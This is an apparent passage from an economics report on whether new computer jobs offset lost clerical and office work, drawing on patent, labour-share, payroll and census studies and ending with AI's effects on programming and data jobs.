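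Occupations with 10% more augmentation patents gained new titles about 1.8% faster over a decade. Automation patents have little link to new titles once the analysis includes both kinds of patent. They correlate with new titles when analyzed alone, but only because the same occupations tend to attract both kinds. The paper's abstract says that automation slows the appearance of new work, but most of the estimates are too close to zero to support that.

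The effects on employment are clearer. In estimates that try to isolate cause and effect, 10% more augmentation patents raised an occupation's employment by about 0.36% over a decade, and 10% more automation patents reduced it by about 0.42%. They use only patenting that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, on the reasoning that nobody could have timed those breakthroughs to suit the later job market.

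Computer patents often augmented some work and automated other work. Patents from 2010–2018 that augmented the work of computer scientists and systems analysts most often automated the work of technicians or clerks. For instance, a patent for a system to secure data matched both the output of computer scientists and the tasks of computer operators and other office machine operators. The offset arises because one invention creates work in one occupation and removes it from another. This fits the history of computer operators, who lost their jobs largely to software that programmers wrote.

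But the estimates can't be added up into a national offset, because they show only whether an occupation grew faster or slower than others in the same industry. An innovation that raised or lowered employment equally in all of the industry's occupations would not show up.

Demographics and trade, as well as technology, affect how quickly occupations gain new titles. As the population's age structure shifted, people bought different goods and services, and the occupations that benefited, including practical nurses, waiters and housekeepers, gained titles faster. Occupations that competed with Chinese imports gained them more slowly. But for computer systems analysts, the patents explain most of the new titles that the researchers' model predicts.

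According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, the wage premium for new work lasts longer when the work comes from technology, probably because such work needs scarcer expertise. Lin found that in 2000 an occupation made up entirely of new titles paid about 40% more than one with no new titles, for workers of similar education, age and other recorded characteristics. Part of this difference may reflect abilities that a census does not record.

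### Working backwards from labour shares

Acemoglu and Restrepo measure reinstatement without looking at jobs at all. In their task model, automation lowers an industry's labour share and new tasks raise it, so they infer both from changes in that share. They begin with the total wages that private employers paid per head of the US population, and split the growth of this wage bill into four parts:

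- The productivity effect is the growth in output per person.
- The composition effect comes from industries growing at different rates. If 1% of national output moves from an industry that pays 40% of its income in wages to one that pays 70%, wages rise by 0.3% of output.
- The substitution effect is the change in labour shares that follows when wages rise or fall relative to the cost of capital, with people and machines still doing the same tasks.
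- The change in task content is whatever remains of the change in each industry's labour share.

They then treat a negative remainder as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement, averaging over five years to reduce the effect of errors in the data.

A hypothetical economy has two industries, banking and healthcare, that pay equal amounts in wages. In banking, the labour share falls from 60% to 57% over five years, a drop of 5%. Higher wages relative to capital costs should have raised it by 1%, so the remainder is −6%. In healthcare, the labour share rises from 60% to 63%, an increase of 5%, and the same adjustment leaves a remainder of +4%. Each industry has half the weight, so displacement is 3% over the five years and reinstatement is 2%, or 0.6% and 0.4% a year.

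Acemoglu and Restrepo did this for 43 industries up to 1987 and for 61 afterwards. In percent of the wage bill per year, they found:

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Growth of the wage bill per head | +2.5 | +1.33 |

Reinstatement offset almost all of the displacement in the first period and half of it in the second. Over the thirty years to 2017, the shortfall reduced demand for labour by about 10%. Faster displacement accounts for nearly two-thirds of the increase in the shortfall between the periods, and weaker reinstatement accounts for the rest. Manufacturing had the heaviest losses, with displacement of about 1.1% a year after 1987.

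Slower productivity growth slowed wage growth more than either did. Growth of the wage bill fell by about 1.2 percentage points a year, and the productivity effect accounts for almost 0.9 points of that slowdown.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that new tasks offset half of the displacement after 1987 is close to the result from comparing occupations, in which computer jobs gained a little under half the share of employment that office work lost. But the two results measure different things, because Acemoglu and Restrepo also count displacement by factory robots and new tasks in hospitals.

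### What the residual cannot identify

An insurer that hires programmers and a hospital that hires genetic counsellors can raise the labour share of their industries by the same amount. The calculation cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only wages, income and the cost of labour and capital.

The effects of computers are especially hard to detect because computers often created and removed work in the same industry. If banks automate tasks worth 6% of their wage bill and add programming and other new tasks worth 4%, the calculation correctly shows a net loss of 2% but counts it as 2% displacement and no reinstatement. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that wherever this happens, their figures are lower bounds on both displacement and reinstatement.

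Outsourcing can distort the figures further. Suppose an insurer has an income of $100 million and pays $60 million of it in wages, including $5 million to its programmers. It moves all its programmers to a software company and buys their services for $5 million. Its income after paying for those services falls to $95 million, and its wages fall to $55 million. Its labour share drops from 60% to 57.9%, which looks like displacement although nobody has lost work. The software industry grows, but if its labour share stays the same, its new jobs count towards the composition effect and not towards reinstatement.

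Many new computer jobs were in specialised companies that sold to other industries, so the method could miss much of the reinstatement people usually associate with computers. Acemoglu and Restrepo found only a small composition effect in both periods, but that effect is a total for the whole economy, so a gain from software could have cancelled out a loss elsewhere.

The remainder also includes changes that have nothing to do with tasks. If firms gain the power to charge higher prices or hold down pay, profits rise relative to wages, and this appears as displacement in the calculation. Moving tasks abroad has the same effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the relationship between automation and the remainder changed little after accounting for offshoring. They left market power for later work.

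They also checked the remainder against more direct evidence for 1987–2017. The remainder was more negative in industries with many robots or routine jobs, and more positive in industries that employed many people in occupations where Lin had found many new titles. These patterns make it more credible that the remainder reflects changes in tasks, although they don't show how many of those tasks came from computers.

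### Weaker reinstatement during the computer boom

If computers created so many jobs, why did measured reinstatement fall after 1987? Computer occupations grew fastest in the 1990s.

Part of the answer is that computer jobs were a small part of all new work. Their share of the labour force rose by about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1970 and 1990, and by about 0.07 points a year between 1990 and 2014. Even at twice the average pay, they added only about 0.06% of total wages a year in the first period and 0.14% in the second. The annual rate of measured reinstatement fell by 0.12 percentage points over roughly the same time. The contribution from new tasks outside computing could therefore have fallen by about 0.2 points a year, more than cancelling out the gain from computer jobs. This comparison is crude, because a rise in an occupation's share of wages is not the same as a rise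 in an industry's labour share, but it shows that computer jobs could easily have grown faster while total reinstatement slowed.

The evidence from job titles suggests that the decline was in middle-paid jobs, such as clerical and factory work. Between 1940 and 1980, new titles appeared across the economy, including in these jobs, in much the same proportions as existing jobs. Typing, bookkeeping and office machine operation gained both new titles and workers. After 1980 far fewer new titles appeared in middle-paid jobs, and new work shifted towards the professions and low-paid services. Computers may have contributed to this change by creating programming work and by doing tasks that would otherwise have become new kinds of clerical work.

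Autor and colleagues also found that innovation became less favourable to labour. A given increase in augmentation patents produced about half as many additional titles after 1980 as before, and had a smaller effect on employment. The job losses associated with automation patents grew. However, the researchers consider their measures too new for firm conclusions about these trends. Even with fewer titles per patent, the total number of new titles need not fall if the number of patents rises.

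Timing also explains some of the puzzle. Acemoglu and Restrepo's second period runs from 1987 to 2017, so its average combines a decade in which computer jobs boomed with a longer stretch in which they grew slowly. The share of the labour force in computer jobs was flat in the 2000s. The move against labour was strongest after the late 1990s, and wages per head hardly grew after 2000.

Finally, some of the fall could come from the method itself. If computers made it more common for one industry to automate old tasks and create new ones at the same time, the estimates would omit more reinstatement and more displacement after 1987 than before. Measured displacement still rose, so the worsening balance between the two is hard to dismiss, even if both figures are too low.

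Acemoglu and Restrepo suspect that incentives changed. The US tax system favours spending on equipment over hiring, large technology companies have built their businesses around automation, and the government has cut its support for long-term research. They do not test these possible explanations.

### New firms and existing firms, 1978–1998

New work may also appear in new companies while existing ones cut jobs. Esposito and Zhang looked for this pattern in Census Bureau data on American employers, grouped by firm age.

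Firms that started in 1978 or later had 45.7 million employees by 1998, or 42.4% of all payroll jobs. Employment at firms that existed before 1978 fell by 5.7 million, or about 8%. In an average year between 1982 and 1998, newly founded firms added 2.8 million jobs and all older firms together lost almost a million.

These figures don't show that computers created the new jobs, since a restaurant that opened in 1985 counts the same as a software company. Firms close and others replace them in any period, so newer firms will always hold a large share of jobs after twenty years. In 66 of 84 industries, firms that had entered since 1977 held more than a quarter of employment by 1998. That looks more like ordinary turnover throughout the economy than the effect of one technology.

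A comparison between industries comes closer to the question. Esposito and Zhang used the patent data of Autor and colleagues to estimate how exposed each industry's occupations were to automation in the 1980s. They then asked what happened in industries where exposure was one standard deviation higher. The results are in percentage points of the industry's total employment in 1978, with standard errors in brackets:

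| | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that existed before 1977 | −4.95 (1.84) | −9.39 (6.57) |
| Firms that entered from 1977 on | +0.82 (1.28) | +5.94 (7.17) |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that existing firms in the more exposed industries lost jobs early and that new firms made up for 63% of the loss by 1998. The early loss is statistically well established, but the later gain is uncertain because its standard error is larger than the estimate itself. The 95% range for the gain runs from about −8 to +20 points, so new firms in these industries might have replaced all of the lost jobs or none. Esposito and Zhang describe the gain as suggestive.

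Another possible cause of the early loss is the recession of the early 1980s, which hit some industries much harder than others. The comparison allows for differences between broad sectors, but not for differences within them, such as between steel and food processing. The loss persisted through the 1980s, after the recession had ended, but this does not rule out the recession as a cause, because a plant that closes in a recession often stays closed.

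The main limitation is that exposure to automation patents doesn't measure exposure to office computers alone, because the patents also cover factory machinery. Esposito and Zhang repeated the comparison using the amount of routine mental work in each industry, which is closer to what clerks did. The differences were small and imprecisely estimated for both existing and new firms.

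## Which workers and places got the new jobs

In the 20 offices from the 1950s that Weinberg studied, few of the clerks whose work the computer took over got jobs in the computer group. Later computer workers differed from clerks in sex and schooling, and many worked in other cities or for other employers.

### Schooling, age and pay

Beckhusen found that 22% of information technology workers had at least a master's degree in 2014, compared with 12% of all workers. At about the same time, only 21% of office workers had a college degree of any kind. Within computing, more than half of computer research scientists had an advanced degree, but only 8% of support specialists did. Support was probably the easiest way into computing for a clerk without a degree, and it made up about an eighth of computing jobs. In 1970, keypunching and machine operation had offered many more openings for such workers.

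More than half of the workers were aged 25 to 44, and the newest occupations had the youngest workforces. Almost half of web developers were under 35, while about a fifth of programmers were over 54. People seem to enter new computer occupations mostly at the start of their careers and then stay in them. That pattern favours school leavers and new graduates over a 50-year-old bookkeeper who needs a new job.

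Computer jobs paid well throughout. The table shows median pay for full-time, year-round workers in 2014 dollars, leaving managers out of the computer rows:

| | 1970 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Men in computer jobs | $74,180 | $80,895 |
| Women in computer jobs | $57,315 | $70,385 |
| All men | $55,690 | $49,150 |
| All women | $31,770 | $39,055 |

Computer jobs raised pay more for women than for men, relative to what others of the same sex earned. Women in these jobs earned about 80% more than women in general in both 1970 and 2014. For men, the premium was 33% in 1970 and 65% in 2014. Part of the premium reflects schooling, so a clerk who moved into a computer job could not have expected to gain all of it.

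### Women's share of computer work

Women held 16% of information technology jobs in 1970, 31% in 1990 and 25% in 2014. Their share of all jobs rose from 38% in 1970 to 47% in 2014. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, covers women employed full time in computer and mathematical occupations. Dividing it by FRED's series for both sexes gives a share of 25% for 2014, the same as Beckhusen's figure, and 27% for 2025.

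| Full-time employees | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 891,000 | 2,160,000 | 29.2% |
| 2011 | 787,000 | 2,509,000 | 23.9% |
| 2025 | 1,706,000 | 4,591,000 | 27.1% |

Between 2000 and 2011, the number of women in computer jobs fell by about 100,000, while the number of men rose by about 350,000. Women have filled three in ten of the jobs added since then.

The fall in women's share of computer jobs is unlikely to be due to a shortage of women graduates. Among employed people aged 25 and over, women became more likely than men to have a bachelor's degree in the mid-2000s, and by 2024, 49% of women had one, against 41% of men, according to BLS. Women may have studied other subjects, however. The mix of computer jobs also affects women's share. In 2014 women made up 38% of database administrators and 37% of systems analysts but only 20% of software developers, the largest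 group. If software development grows faster than the other occupations, women's overall share falls even if their share of each occupation stays the same.

The rise from 16% to 31% is also misleading, because the Census series leaves out keypunch and computer operators. In 1970 there were about 290,000 keypunch operators and 150,000 computer operators. If women made up 90% of the first group and 13% of the second, roughly in line with the insurers that BLS surveyed in 1963, they held about 40% of all computer jobs in 1970, including these. That was slightly more than their share of jobs in general. Data entry has since shrunk so much that including it today hardly changes women's share, which would be below 29% even if every remaining data entry keyer were a woman. On this broader count, women held a larger share of computer jobs in 1970 than they do now, though in the worst-paid ones.

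Women still held 70.9% of office and administrative support jobs in January 2026, but 26.5% of computer and mathematical jobs, according to BLS. New computer jobs therefore offset the loss of office work much less for women than for men. If office work had kept its 1980 share of employment, there would be about 11.5 million more office jobs. If women held 71% of those, they would have 8.2 million and men 3.3 million.

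Women held about 1.75 million computer and mathematical jobs in January 2026, enough to offset at most a fifth of their missing office jobs. Men held 4.87 million. If computer occupations had kept their 1980 share of the labour force, they would have about 1.3 million jobs today. Even if men had held all of those, their gain would be about 3.6 million jobs, more than they lost. The rough national figure of one new computer job for every two missing office jobs therefore combines a surplus for men with a large shortfall for women.

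This calculation doesn't mean that 6 million women were out of work. The share of women with a job rose from 47.7% in 1980 to 55.2% in 2024, when 30% of working women were in professional jobs, many of them in health care and education. Some women would have left clerical work for these careers even if offices hadn't adopted computers.

Software development pays much more than clerical work. *The Numbers Don’t Add Up* (2026), a fact sheet from the Institute for Women's Policy Research, gives median weekly earnings for full-time workers in 2025. Women who were software developers earned $2,383, about two and a half times as much as women who were secretaries ($940) or general office clerks ($924). Female developers earned 94.5% as much as male developers, an unusually small gap, but only 20.5% of developers were women.

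### What happens to people who lose their jobs

Researchers need records that follow individuals to find out what happened to displaced workers. Counts of occupations compare different people in different years, so they would look the same whether a typist who lost her job in 1985 became a programmer, became a cashier or retired.

*Heterogeneous Effects of Job Displacement on Earnings* (2020) studies American workers who lost jobs in 1997 and 1998, when computer employment was growing very fast. It estimates that they earned on average $68 a week less than they would have otherwise, a loss equal to 13% of their previous pay. But an estimated 45% earned more than they would have if they had kept their jobs, so the average includes both large gains and large losses. Only 14% were unemployed in 1998.

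These figures cover all displaced workers and don't show how many moved into technical jobs. Losses tended to be largest for older men with degrees and for people who would have earned a lot, groups that did not include most clerks. The boom also made new jobs easier to find. Employers usually cut clerical work by leaving vacancies unfilled, so many of the people affected were young people who never lost a job but had to find other work instead of becoming clerks.

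### Telephone operators before the computer

An earlier case lets us compare these young people with those who already had the job. In the 1920s, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the dominant telephone company, introduced dial telephones and mechanical switches on more than half of the US network. Outside the big cities, it usually converted a whole city at once.

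Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what happened after these conversions. Their sample was 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched to dial by 1940. They compared changes in those 261 cities with changes in similar-sized cities that had not switched. The study concentrates on young, white, American-born women because most operators belonged to that group.

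After a conversion, the number of young operators fell by 50% to 80%. About 2% of young women's jobs disappeared almost immediately, and because operators changed jobs often, many more women than that lost a possible first job. But the proportion of young women in work did not measurably fall in later years. Among those working, the share employed as operators dropped by about 1.5 percentage points, while the share in secretarial and typing jobs rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant jobs by 0.8, together offsetting nearly nine-tenths of the drop. The youngest women more often went into restaurant work, which paid less, so the offset in wages was probably smaller.

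By the usual statistical standards, Feigenbaum and Gross can't quite rule out a fall in total employment as large as the loss of operator jobs. The growth in typing and restaurant work is better evidence that other employers took these women on. Newspaper advertisements for typists and waitresses also became about 20% more common after a conversion, although those for secretaries and stenographers did not.

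Feigenbaum and Gross see the growth in jobs as reinstatement, with employers finding new uses for workers who had become available. Cheaper telephone calls do not explain it, because dialling saved an estimated 2.4 seconds per call and telephone charges usually went up. Typing and waitressing were not new occupations, so counting them as new tasks stretches the term's usual meaning. Young women's employment did fall after a conversion in the places where the Great Depression was most severe.

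The machines created some jobs for maintenance technicians, who were mostly men. Telephone companies did not hire more young women for other kinds of work. When computers came later, the jobs closest to the new technology also went to a different group from the workers it displaced.

Women who were already operators did worse than those who came after them. To follow them from one census to the next, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website, because many women had changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators in converted cities differed from comparable operators elsewhere in several ways:

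- They were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators.
- Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have a job at all.
- Those still working were about 11 points more likely to have changed occupation or industry.
- The typical pay of their occupations had fallen by about 5%, while it had risen by about 8% for operators in cities without dial.

The last figure is based on the median pay in each worker's occupation, so it would miss a pay cut within the same occupation. Other research that Feigenbaum and Gross cite also finds lower earnings and employment among people in declining occupations, but with bigger losses for the young or less skilled, so older people are not always the worst affected.

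When machines replaced operators overnight in the 1930s, young women could still become typists because office work was expanding. Typists who lost their jobs in the 1990s had to look for work while the office sector was shrinking as a share of employment. The effects may therefore have been no milder, even though computers usually took over only part of a clerk's job, and did so over several years.

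The ages of today's workers are consistent with a similar change between generations. In 2025, 17.8% of working women aged 55 to 64 were in office support, compared with 14.4% of those aged 25 to 34, according to BLS. In 2024, 2.0% of the older group and 3.2% of the younger group worked in computer and mathematical jobs. Figures from a single year can't separate differences between generations from the effects of age, though, and some women may move into office work as they get older.

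### Which cities gained new work

Berger and Frey, in *Technology Shocks and Urban Evolutions*, asked whether the spread of the personal computer changed which American cities created new kinds of jobs. They used Lin's lists of new job titles for the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s to estimate how many people in each of 363 cities held those jobs.

They first scored every occupation on how much it depended on cognitive tasks, such as planning and mathematics, compared with routine and manual ones:

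cognitive intensity = ln(cognitive score) − ln(routine score) − ln(manual score).

They then calculated the share of each city's workers who were in highly cognitive occupations in 1970, defined as those making up the top quarter of national employment on this scale. Because the 1970 share predates the personal computer, personal computers could not have caused it.

In the 1970s, cities with more cognitive work had less new work than others, but after 1980 they had more. If a city's share of cognitive work in 1970 was 10 percentage points higher than another's, about the difference between Pittsburgh and Philadelphia, its proportion of workers in new job titles rose by 1.6 points more after 1980, relative to the 1970s. The estimate is 2.0 points after allowing for differences in population, manufacturing, education and other 1970 characteristics, and it was larger in the 1990s than in the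 1980s.

In 1970, 30% of workers in San Francisco and 14% in the small city of Indiana, Pennsylvania, were in highly cognitive jobs. By 2000, an estimated 7.4% of San Francisco's workers and 2.7% of Indiana's had job titles that had appeared during the previous decade. The main estimate is 0.156 points for each point of difference in the 1970 shares, so the 16-point difference would account for about 2.5 points, or 53%, of the 4.7-point gap. This is rough, because the estimate measures a change since the 1970s, not the gap in 2000.

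The measure covers all new titles, including those outside computing. But computer occupations dominated the top of Lin's list for the 1990s, and industries whose staff used computers more also had more new titles. Differences in computer use accounted for about 27% of the variation between industries in 2000.

The reversal already appears between the 1970s and the 1980s, and Lin's lists for both decades came from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, so the change of catalogue can't explain it. A more serious limitation is that Berger and Frey, like Lin, assumed that workers in an occupation are spread evenly over its titles, so a programmer in Indiana counts as doing as much new work as one in San Francisco. If new titles within each occupation also cluster in dense, skilled cities, as Lin's work suggests, the true gap was wider.

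Much of the advantage came from the people and industries in these cities. When Berger and Frey compared workers of similar age, sex, education and broad industry, the estimate fell from 2.0 points to 0.7. They regard 0.7 as a lower limit because new work may itself have attracted the graduates, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect.

People moved to cities with more cognitive work. A city with 10 points more of it in 1970 gained about 18% in population relative to others after 1980, although the gain was smaller when Berger and Frey compared cities within the same state or region. Wages also grew faster in these cities, but higher rents probably offset some of the increase. A clerk in a declining town also had to be able to move to take a new job in San Francisco, and Berger and Frey note that educated workers are particularly mobile.

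The cities that gained new work may also have lost clerical jobs. San Francisco's banks and insurers employed clerks as well as programmers, and Berger and Frey did not measure clerical job losses. Dillender and Forsythe did, and found that computer jobs grew in the areas where office support jobs shrank. These computer jobs were probably in technical support. Software development can happen anywhere, so it could concentrate in a few cities while support staff remained spread out. The two studies are compatible if they mostly reflect different kinds of computer work.

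### New jobs at other firms and in other countries

A firm without a computer could send its time cards to a service bureau, a company that processed other firms' data by computer for a fee. The firm then needed fewer payroll clerks, while the bureau needed keypunch operators, machine operators and programmers. Later, firms bought ready-made programs from software companies, hired contractors to adapt them, and paid outside suppliers to run their systems.

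In the Norwegian surveys that Veld and Krogstie compiled, the share of main systems built in-house fell from 58% in 1993 to 13% in 2013. By then, most of the people who had written a typical organisation's main systems must have worked for someone else. In the United States, the computer systems design industry, which builds and manages systems for customers, employs more computer and mathematical workers than any other industry, according to Data USA's *Computer & mathematical occupations*.

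Buying software from a specialist can also reduce the number of programming jobs. Suppose 1,000 firms each employ five programmers to write and maintain a payroll system. If they all switch to a package from a software company with 100 programmers, and each firm keeps one programmer to adapt it, the total falls from 5,000 to 1,100. The reduction is smaller if the package needs more adapting for each customer.

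Programming can also move abroad, because a programmer can send finished code over a network. Suppose an American insurer cuts 100 clerical jobs and its new system needs 40 computer workers, of whom 10 work for the insurer, 15 for a software company in Ohio and 15 for a contractor in India. The offset is 10% at the insurer, 25% in the United States and 40% in the two countries together. All three figures are correct, but the insurer's former clerks could realistically have applied only for the jobs in the United States.

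American employers also brought foreign workers to the United States. In 2014, 24% of information technology workers and 39% of software developers were born abroad, compared with 17% of all workers. Beckhusen suggests that one reason was the H-1B visa, which lets employers hire skilled foreign workers for up to six years. In 1999, 59% of these visas were for information technology jobs, and people from India received nearly three-quarters of those. These jobs count in the American totals, even though many of the people who took them had never competed for clerical work in the United States.

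Trade can also make new computer jobs seem to offset more of the American job losses than they did. When a company in Seattle sells accounting software to a German manufacturer, the programming job is in the United States and the displaced bookkeeper is in Germany. A country that exports a lot of software can therefore have more computer jobs than its own offices' use of computers created, while a country that imports it may lose clerical work and gain mainly support jobs. Clerical work can also move abroad. If an American insurer scans its claim forms and has someone in another country type in the data, an American clerk loses work to another clerk, and the computer only makes the move possible.

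## What AI is doing to programming, maintenance and data jobs

An insurer can send programming or data entry abroad because workers can receive and return the work as files. For the same reason, it can give much of that work to an AI system, so many of the jobs that computers created are among the most exposed to AI.

### Why computer work suits AI

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding tools, take in and produce text. Programs are text, and so are the fault reports that start repairs, the questions users send to help desks and the queries data scientists write to search databases. The models could also learn from the vast amount of code that programmers had published.

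Software can also test much of the result. A payroll program should turn 46 hours at $2 an hour into $98 before tax, and a computer can check thousands of such cases in seconds. An AI system can write some code, run the tests, read the error messages and try again without waiting for a person. AI companies use similar tests in training, rewarding a model when its code passes. The quality of a model's legal advice is much harder to test automatically.

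As of late 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can search a large program, change it in several places and test the changes. Many of the tasks they complete would take an experienced developer a day or more. In maintenance, they can trace a fault through code written by people who left years ago, which was the hard part of the year-2000 repairs. In data work, they read scanned forms, write queries and run routine analyses. Hardware repair is the main exception among computer roles because someone still has to open the machine.

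Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include, and someone has to decide what the program should do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide software work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. They argue that AI compresses the building, while the other two parts are hard to automate for reasons that better models alone won't overcome. That is plausible where a payroll department and its managers disagree about what they want. But even if people still do all of the deciding and delivering, a firm may need fewer of them, because writing and testing code used to take up much of their time.

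The Bureau of Labor Statistics now groups occupations by their exposure to AI. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the bureau combines three measures of what AI could do in each occupation with two measures of what people use the AI assistants Claude and Copilot for. It converts every score to a rank, takes the median rank for each kind of measure, and sorts the occupations into four groups. The trade news site TechInformed reports that web developers are among the 206 occupations in the group with the highest exposure.

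The categories are a rough guide at best. The three measures of what AI could do are based on AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier, and the ranking doesn't distinguish AI that does a job from AI that helps someone do it. BLS expects the number of web developers to grow by nearly 4% over ten years despite their very high exposure to AI.

### Counts and job advertisements since 2022

Overall computer employment grew by about 3% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. But payroll in the computer systems design industry has declined from a late-2022 peak, as Esposito and Zhang show with data up to September 2026. Only 29% of software developers work in that industry, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, so banks, manufacturers and software publishers could be hiring while systems design firms shrink.

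Advertisements for software jobs have partly recovered from their fall after early 2022, when listings on the job site Indeed peaked. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 15% rise in US listings, led by senior and AI-related roles, and a 20% fall in employment among young developers. Advertisements are an imperfect measure of hiring, because employers may advertise a post and never fill it, or hire through a referral without advertising. AI may also have made advertisements less reliable. Research from 2025 suggests that it leads employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling.

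New computing graduates are struggling to find work. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026), an Associated Press report, put unemployment among recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering at about 7.1%. Graduates in philosophy and art history had higher employment rates than they did. Hollingsworth and Forster attribute this partly to the huge number of students who chose computing during the boom. Around 1970, by contrast, employers had far more openings for programmers and analysts than there were computing graduates.

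The most detailed official counts are older. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) covers May 2025. The table compares it with figures for May 2024 from Singulariki, a website that reproduces BLS data:

| Occupation | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 109,870 | 92,230 | −16.1% |
| Web developers | 78,860 | 70,190 | −11.0% |
| Database administrators | 73,180 | 69,990 | −4.4% |
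| Network support specialists | 146,450 | 146,190 | −0.2% |
| Database architects | 64,770 | 67,140 | +3.7% |

Computer occupations together gained 41,060 jobs, or 0.9%, over the same year, according to Miano's (2026) analysis of BLS data in *More H-1Bs than There Are Computer Jobs*. Some of these occupations lost jobs, and the losses were largest in those that mostly involve writing code to someone else's design. Jobs designing databases increased, while jobs running them decreased. This fits the idea that AI takes over carrying out designs before it takes over making them, but these occupations are small, and programming was shrinking long before AI could write code.

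Some programmers were probably just reclassified as developers. In the BLS series that includes the self-employed, the number of developers was 1,692,100 in 2023, hardly changed in 2024 and reached 1,717,800 in 2025. The gain in the last year was somewhat over 20,000, enough to account for all 17,640 lost programming jobs. The programmer count can be misleading by itself. An earlier press report, reposted on Slashdot as *US Programming Jobs Plunge 27.5% in Two Years*, covered a period in which the number of developers, a far larger group, fell by only 0.3%.

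The employer survey would also take up to three years to fully show a sudden change in the mix of jobs, because its estimates for May 2025 use answers that employers gave between November 2022 and May 2025.

Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, points out that the United States had more software developers per head in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly, to about $148,000. This is good evidence against a collapse in developer jobs, but the number of developers might have grown faster without AI. It grew by about 1.5% from 2023 to 2025, which is very slow for this occupation.

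Computer support also remains a large occupation. Employers had 863,380 computer support specialists in May 2025, with average pay of $69,790. Much of their work is answering questions in text, which AI can do, but some specialists visit users, set up equipment or deal with faults that an automated assistant has failed to solve.

### The ten-year projections

BLS still expects strong growth for developers, but it has cut its projection twice:

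| Ten-year projection | Developers | Developer jobs added | Database administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | +17.9% | 303,700 | +8.2% |
| 2024–34 | +15.8% | 267,700 | −0.7% |
| 2025–35 | +10.2% | 174,700 | −0.1% |

The middle projection for developers comes from *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34*, by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The expected gain in developer jobs has fallen by more than 40% in two years. WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook* also lists BLS projections for 2025–35 of −7.3% for programmers, +7.9% for systems analysts and +9.4% for database architects. BLS expects demand for software that uses AI, for robotics and for computer security to keep developers in work.

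The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects employment in computer and mathematical occupations as a whole to grow by 7.3% (*Employment Projections*, 2026). That would add about 384,000 jobs to the 5.26 million counted in the employer survey. BLS expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs. If BLS is right, the computer jobs gained will equal about half the office jobs lost, much the same proportion as since 1980.

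BLS assumes full employment in 2035, so its projections can't forecast a general loss of jobs. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, projected output would rise but projected employment would stay the same. BLS also assumes that technology advances at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster.

That warning deserves more weight than it usually gets, given how much AI coding has improved since 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adjusts its projections for some occupations to account for AI, and computer work is one of the areas where it concentrates these changes. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the adjustments are conservative. In slides for the National Academies, BLS staff expected AI to moderate or reduce demand for some occupations,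 but not eliminate it.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same group of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in a typical month. They divided occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up.

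Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more departures, much as the offices that BLS studied in the 1950s had cut clerical jobs. Base pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

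The headline figure has changed several times, partly because the method changed. Earlier versions gave a relative decline of 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September 2025, both after adjusting for events that affected whole firms. The newest version uses the simpler comparison above. By that measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four percentage points over the next eleven months. Subtracting the earlier 13% from the newest figure would give six points, but that would mix two methods.

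These figures cover all exposed occupations, including customer service, and are not estimates for programmers specifically. The pattern persists when the researchers leave out computer occupations and technology firms, so a slump in the technology industry does not fully explain what has happened to young people in exposed jobs.

The 19% is also a gap between two groups, not a count of jobs lost. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers, and ten people who would have taken exposed jobs take other jobs instead. The groups then have 90 and 110 workers, a gap of 18%, though nobody is out of work. In the ADP firms, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2%, so much of the gap could reflect this kind of move. Such a move is still a loss for a graduate who wanted to be a developer and works in a shop instead.

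Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. They note that exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. They also report that the gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, and that it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and manufacturers.

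### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and taxes

Hiring by technology companies surged in 2021, when much of life moved online. Job listings peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started the fall. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports the same timing for exposed work in general. Companies that had overhired needed few new graduates for some time.

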